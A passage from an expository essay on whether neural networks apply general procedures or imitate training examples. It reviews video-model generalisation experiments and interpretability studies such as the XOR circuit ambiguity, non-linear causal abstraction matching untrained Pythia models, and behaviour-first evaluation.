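Kang and colleagues concluded that, in unfamiliar cases, the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a physical law. When they trained a model only on fast balls and gave it the first frames of a slow one, the ball tended to speed up. When they added mirror-image videos to the training data, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned round and moved left.

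Closeness in velocity doesn't explain that reversal, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. If the model was imitating the closest example, it must have measured closeness by something other than velocity.

To find out what counts as close, the researchers made pairs of attributes conflict. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square, and a red square turned into a red ball, with no exceptions in 1,400 tests. Similar experiments showed that models prioritise preserving colour, then size, then velocity and finally shape.

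Kang and colleagues think this order reflects how many pixels would have to change. If a ball of radius $r$ becomes a square of the same width and colour, only the corners change, an area of $(4-\pi)r^2 \approx 0.86r^2$. If it keeps its shape and changes colour, the whole ball changes, an area of about $3.14r^2$. They tested this idea with blue balls and red rings, because turning a ring into a ball also means filling the hole. As the explanation predicts, the model no longer always preserved colour over shape, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring.

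These results are strong evidence against a general procedure for motion, but they fit more than one of the other candidate processes. Every blue object in the training videos was a square, so a model could have turned the blue ball into a square by copying the closest video or by applying a learned rule of thumb that blue things are square.

### Newer video models

The evidence on newer models is less controlled. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way consistent with gravity and conservation of momentum. But bouncing balls are common in online videos, so this test is closer to Kang and colleagues' tests inside the training range. The 2026 survey *World Models* concludes that current video generators have learned regularities such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but do not enforce physical laws.

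Text prompts make the process harder to identify. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a video because the model represents the physics of the scene or because the prompt describes the fall.

Kang and colleagues' test is hard to repeat on commercial models because outsiders don't know what the training videos contained. An alternative test could give a model only the first frames of a ball falling at a sixth of the usual acceleration, as it would on the Moon. A model that inferred the acceleration from those frames should continue the slow fall, while one that relied on familiar examples would probably speed the ball up.

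### Why there is no such formula for language models

Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicts every pixel of an image, so a single image can count against it. Kang and colleagues' explanation predicts only the kind of mistake a model will make, but their method works on models with attention, which the formula doesn't fully cover.

Attention also makes it harder to find a similar formula for large language models. If a model could use only the last few words, its best prediction would come from counting what followed those words in the training data. But attention removes that limit, and the image formula was already much less accurate for a network with attention.

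Language models pose a deeper difficulty because most long prompts never occur in training, and the training objective doesn't define a best answer for those prompts. A diffusion model's objective does define a best estimate for every possible input, because any noisy image could have come from any training image, even if most of these sources are very unlikely. Kamb and Ganguli could therefore work out how locality and equivariance change that estimate. A theory of language models would have to explain how the network extends what it has learned to new prompts, which is what we wanted to find out.

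The amount of data is a practical problem too. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images with 1,024 pixels each, so the formula requires comparing about 51 million patches. The OLMo models' training data contain about 90,000 times as many tokens. Later training also changes language models, so a formula based only on predicting the next token would not describe the finished model.

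## Whether inspection can single out one process

Researchers have no formula for language models like the one for image generators, so they have to infer a model's process from what they can measure and change inside it. Block's lookup machine showed that very different processes can produce the same outputs. Three studies from 2025 raise similar problems for inspection, finding that many explanations can fit the same internal evidence and that some standard checks give good results even for networks that have learned nothing.

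### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Exclusive or, or XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The result is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A program could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check for the two successful cases separately:

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

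In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then asked which program it had learned. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning every set of units and connections that links the inputs to the output.

Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways that fitted their recorded activity, for a total of about 45,500 readings.

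They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate programs and looking for places in the network that could hold the programs' intermediate results. They tested each place with activation patching, checking whether the output changed as it would if the network were running the program. They found 159 ways of matching a program to the network that passed every test, including at least one for each program.

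One unit can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose its activity is 0 when inputs A and B are both 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes "A or B" if we count activity above 0.5 as "on", and "A and B" if we set the threshold at 1.5. Given two such units, we can explain XOR equally well by calling the first "or" and the second "and" or by swapping the labels.

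Some of the 45,500 explanations may therefore differ only in how they label the same numbers. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss as differences in labelling, because they also predicted the effects of changing the network.

The problem gets worse in larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. More than one explanation remained even when they preferred the simplest. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models learn far more than four tasks, which may rule out many explanations, but the models are much too large for anyone to count those that remain.

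XOR is also an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, ignoring the noise the researchers added. Once a tester has tried all four, no new input could distinguish between two explanations that fit the results. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. They checked these circuits on training images, so new images might rule some out.

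Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if the explanations we have let us predict and control the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and question whether a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without treating any of these levels as the only real one, and the best level depends on what they want to know.

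This is a good reply when two explanations describe a network at different levels of detail, but the XOR explanations are all at the same level and have the same purpose. If a unit computes "or" under one explanation and "and" under another, the two may predict different results for the next edit, and we would still want to know which is right.

### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

To test whether a network follows a program, researchers need to say where the hidden state encodes the program's variables. They usually allow only linear descriptions, which in effect rotate the hidden state and assign some of the rotated coordinates to each variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without this restriction.

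They let the description, $\phi$, be any reversible function. It turns a hidden state $h$ into two lists of numbers, $v$ for the program's variable and $r$ for everything else. The researchers run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and combine the results:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}(v_{\text{source}},\ r_{\text{base}})$$

The network then continues from $h'$. The match is perfect if its output is always what the program would give after the same swap.

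Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any program that solves it. The possible inputs must form a countable set, as texts do. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and, for each possible answer, must have some hidden state that leads to it. The network must also have enough units to lay out the program's steps in order.

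The proof works because $h'$ is usually a hidden state that no real input produces. With enough freedom in choosing $\phi$, we can make each of these artificial states one from which the remaining layers produce the answer we want. The success then comes from $\phi$ rather than from anything the network normally does.

They also tried this on language models from the Pythia family, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The program had one variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order the second time or in reverse. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But with a flexible $\phi$, the program perfectly matched untrained, randomly weighted copies of every size.

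A linear $\phi$ gave more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, it matched almost perfectly only after full training, and its score rose roughly as the model's performance did.

Allowing only linear descriptions would therefore avoid the problem, but it could miss information that a model uses, as the first Othello probes did. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how much freedom to allow. A practical safeguard is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, as Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on random tags. On another task, the most flexible $\phi$ scored more than 80% on an untrained network, so a score of 85% on the trained one would be weak evidence.

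In practice, a flexible $\phi$ doesn't always find a match. On the same task, the score for one program stayed at around 50% no matter how the researchers described the hidden state. They think $\phi$ was still not flexible enough.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Many features come from sparse autoencoders, which resemble the transcoders described earlier but reconstruct a hidden state instead of imitating a layer. Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct the state and how well short, automatically written descriptions fit their features.

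*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores for trained Pythia models and versions with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, possibly because even a random network's hidden states depend on the current word. A feature that is active on "boat" can therefore have a clear and accurate label even if the network has learned nothing about boats. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and measures of how abstract the features are.

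Sparse autoencoders can also learn different features when they start from different random weights, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They add that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training, so it is unclear which findings would hold for another model.

These results mean that a convincing label is weak evidence about a model's process. They are less of a problem for the experiments on Claude's rhymes, which tested the "rabbit" features by suppressing them. The edits also differ, because Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible $\phi$ to produce the desired answers after a swap, while the transcoder's training didn't use the effects of later edits. The researchers studying Claude still chose which features to edit, but they couldn't shape the features to make the edits work.

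### Predicting results that nobody has seen

The main reply to all three objections is that an explanation should predict behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find it. Biderman and colleagues compare this with a prediction Darwin made in 1862. After examining an orchid with nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 cm long, he concluded that there must be a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Others found the moth more than forty years later.

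Tang and colleagues made such a prediction about a language model in their study of the seven boxes. They found that the model marked a removed object as gone from every box, and correctly predicted that it would often mishandle an instruction to remove an object from a box that didn't contain it. Someone who tested only behaviour could have found this too, but would have had little reason to try such a strange instruction.

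However, testing on new inputs of the same kind is not enough. Sutter and colleagues stress that their proof doesn't guarantee that $\phi$ will work on inputs that weren't used to find it. But when they scored their matches on held-out examples, the untrained language models still reached 100%.

A much simpler test shows that those matches are misleading. If an untrained model followed the program, it would complete the unedited sentence with "Juana", but it doesn't. An explanation of a trained model needs a harder test, such as a sentence with three names or one in which Kristi gives the mango back. Researchers should write down the answers the explanation predicts, including any mistakes, before they run the model.

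Even this can't separate explanations that predict the same answer to every possible question, as the clock and pizza methods of addition can.

### Two models that write database queries

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. The requests used synonyms for the names in the database, so the correct query for "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" was "SELECT website FROM backup".

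One copy always received a description of the database table that included the names "website" and "backup". The other never did, so it had to learn from its training examples that "url" often corresponds to "website". It could do this with a stored template and a list of word pairs.

| Training | Test | Whole query correct | Names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| with description | with description | 94.0% | 99.1% |
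| without | without | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| with description | without | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| without | with description | 10.4% | 83.6% |

Habibi and colleagues emphasise that the second copy got 93.5% of the names right without learning to read a description. Their results suggest that accuracy can reveal this difference, although they argue that it can't. When each copy is tested under the conditions it was trained for, the two differ by 22 percentage points in fully correct queries. Without the description, the first copy gets no query completely right. The unfamiliar format may explain part of that drop, since adding a description also made the second copy much worse.

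For their internal test, they used 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the description. A model passed on a pair if it met three conditions:

1. Changing the word shifts the model's preference between the right name and a wrong one by more than a set amount.
2. Activation patching at that word, in a single layer, undoes at least 90% of the shift.
3. The layer that works most often across all the pairs also works for this one.

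The copy trained with descriptions passed on 76 pairs, and the copy trained without them passed on 59. If we treat the two results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The difference is in the expected direction, but the copy trained without descriptions still passed more than half the time. Someone who tested only that copy could easily conclude from its score that it had learned to use the description.

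The second condition is probably too easy to meet. The prompts differ in one word, so restoring that word's hidden state in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word back, and would work whatever process the model used afterwards. In the copy trained with descriptions, the first three layers accounted for 89% of the passes. Most of the useful evidence probably comes from the first condition, which requires only the model's output scores. The two copies differed more clearly on that condition, with an average shift of 1.88 for the copy trained with descriptions and 0.65 for the other.

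Habibi and colleagues recommend their method only for tasks with a well-defined intended algorithm. They exclude creative writing, because several quite different processes could be equally good.

### A competition to predict which answers are fragile

In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose a larger test using olympiad-level mathematics. Each competition entry receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will get most of the altered versions wrong. In one problem, for instance, the organisers can vary a triangle's side lengths and calculate each new answer with a short program.

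The plan includes 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished, and at least eight models. The final test will use 30 of the problems, giving about 240 combinations of problem and model. The organisers relate the competition to two 2025 studies with a similar aim, one by Huang and colleagues on internal circuits and one by Li and colleagues on attention patterns.

Two simple methods were tested on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe of its hidden states predicted robustness with 58% accuracy, and a method based on the model's confidence during its chain of thought reached 69%. Guessing would give 50%. The model's internal states therefore seem to contain some information about which answers are fragile, but neither method identifies the process that produced them. A model may just be less confident about problems that are hard for it.

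Better predictions would help people choose reliable models, but they wouldn't necessarily show that a model uses a general procedure. A stored template also works for new side lengths, so the altered versions of the problem would need to change its structure too.

### Are outputs ever enough?

Researchers also disagree about which kind of evidence should come first. Konigsberg argues in *Beyond Behavior* that outputs alone can't support claims about process, even with better benchmarks, because several mechanisms could produce any given output.

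But Konigsberg also recommends changing the inputs systematically and testing whether a skill transfers to a new subject. These are behavioural tests too. They help because a mechanism has to account for every result, not just one:

$$M(o_1,\dots,o_n) = M(o_1)\cap\dots\cap M(o_n)$$

Each output $o_i$ comes from a different input, and each new result either removes some mechanisms from the set or leaves it unchanged. Internal measurements narrow the set further, but the XOR network shows that thousands of explanations can remain. The underdetermination that Konigsberg finds in behavioural tests therefore also affects inspection.

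Konigsberg discusses a psychology experiment that shows how much behaviour can reveal. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees between the positions, which suggested that they were rotating the object in their minds. Their answers alone wouldn't have shown this. A language model's errors and the probabilities it assigns to different answers can provide similar detail.

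Konigsberg also suggests comparing problems that have a familiar structure and new content with problems that have a new structure and familiar content. A system that reasons should do better on the first kind, and one that memorises should do better on the second. But doing better on the first kind is not enough to identify reasoning, because a system that fills in a template would do so too.

### Intervening on the mechanism

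Millière and Buckner argue that research on what language models can do has to go beyond behavioural tests and probes. They say a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, just as a device could work out from the ripples on a pond which letters someone threw in. They therefore want researchers to intervene on hidden states.

The matches with untrained networks show that a successful intervention isn't sufficient by itself. An intervention is more convincing when the method for finding the information never uses the model's answers. Millière and Buckner describe one such method, which researchers have used to study how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. They train linear probes to tell whether a word is inside a relative clause, then change the hidden state so that the probes give the opposite result. If the model uses this information, changing the result in one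 direction should increase its agreement errors, and changing it in the other direction should reduce them.

Millière and Buckner also adopt a condition from philosophical theories of representation. A hidden state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, affects behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent that thing. The third requirement suggests a test that needs no artificial hidden states. Suppose a probe usually reads the boat's noon position correctly from the hidden state, but on one trip it reads 4 km west when the boat was 4 km east. If the model relies on the state the probe reads, its answer for 15:00 should be 10 km west instead of the correct 2 km west.

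An untrained network would fail this test because it gives no sensible answers. The test isn't conclusive for a trained one, since misreading "east" as "west" at the start could cause both errors separately. Editing the position at noon would help rule that out.

### Starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede want researchers to observe a model's behaviour in many settings before inspecting its internal computation to explain that behaviour. They argue, with an example borrowed from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Their argument is about whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, but it also applies to identifying which process a model uses.

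Another of their examples concerns weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Researchers had been applying signals to the whole fish, but when they watched the fish hunt, they realised that signals from prey affect only a small area. They then applied signals of that kind and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

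Testing behaviour first rules out untrained networks, because they fail the task. It also reduces the risk of explaining a skill that the model doesn't have. It helps less with the XOR network, whose behaviour is completely known but still fits thousands of explanations. The study of the seven boxes partly reversed this order, because an internal finding led to the most revealing behavioural test.

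Williams and colleagues see less of a conflict between behavioural and internal evidence. They recommend studying unusual cases and patterns of failure to suggest possible mechanisms. They also point out that interventions already depend on behaviour, because researchers judge them by how the output changes. On this view, whether each kind of evidence can correct the other matters more than which comes first.

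### Several processes at once

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from memorised passages and shallow shortcuts to general procedures. The output depends on their combined effect, so they think it is a mistake to expect a single process, and asking whether the model reasons or memorises can be misleading.

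One example is judging whether an argument is logically valid. Researchers found a general mechanism that responds to the argument's form, but others that respond to its content can override it. The model therefore doesn't always follow its general procedure for logic, and it accepts a valid argument about apples being fruits more readily than an equally valid one that implies some apples are institutions.

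This view makes some of the XOR results less puzzling. If several circuits can each compute the answer, the network may contain more than one working mechanism, and finding one doesn't rule out the others. But a mixture of mechanisms can't explain why the same unit can be interpreted in several incompatible ways. Allowing for a mixture also doesn't stop researchers from finding mechanisms that aren't there, as happened with the untrained Pythia models.

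Researchers could also use the idea of a mixture to explain away any failed prediction, by saying that another mechanism took over. To avoid this, they need to predict which mechanism should dominate on which inputs, then test the prediction by disabling the mechanisms one at a time. On the original river problem, a rule of thumb and a general procedure would both favour "2 km west", so disabling either might change nothing. In the version where the boat is tied up for an hour, only the general procedure favours the correct answer, the starting point, so disabling it should make the wrong answer more likely.
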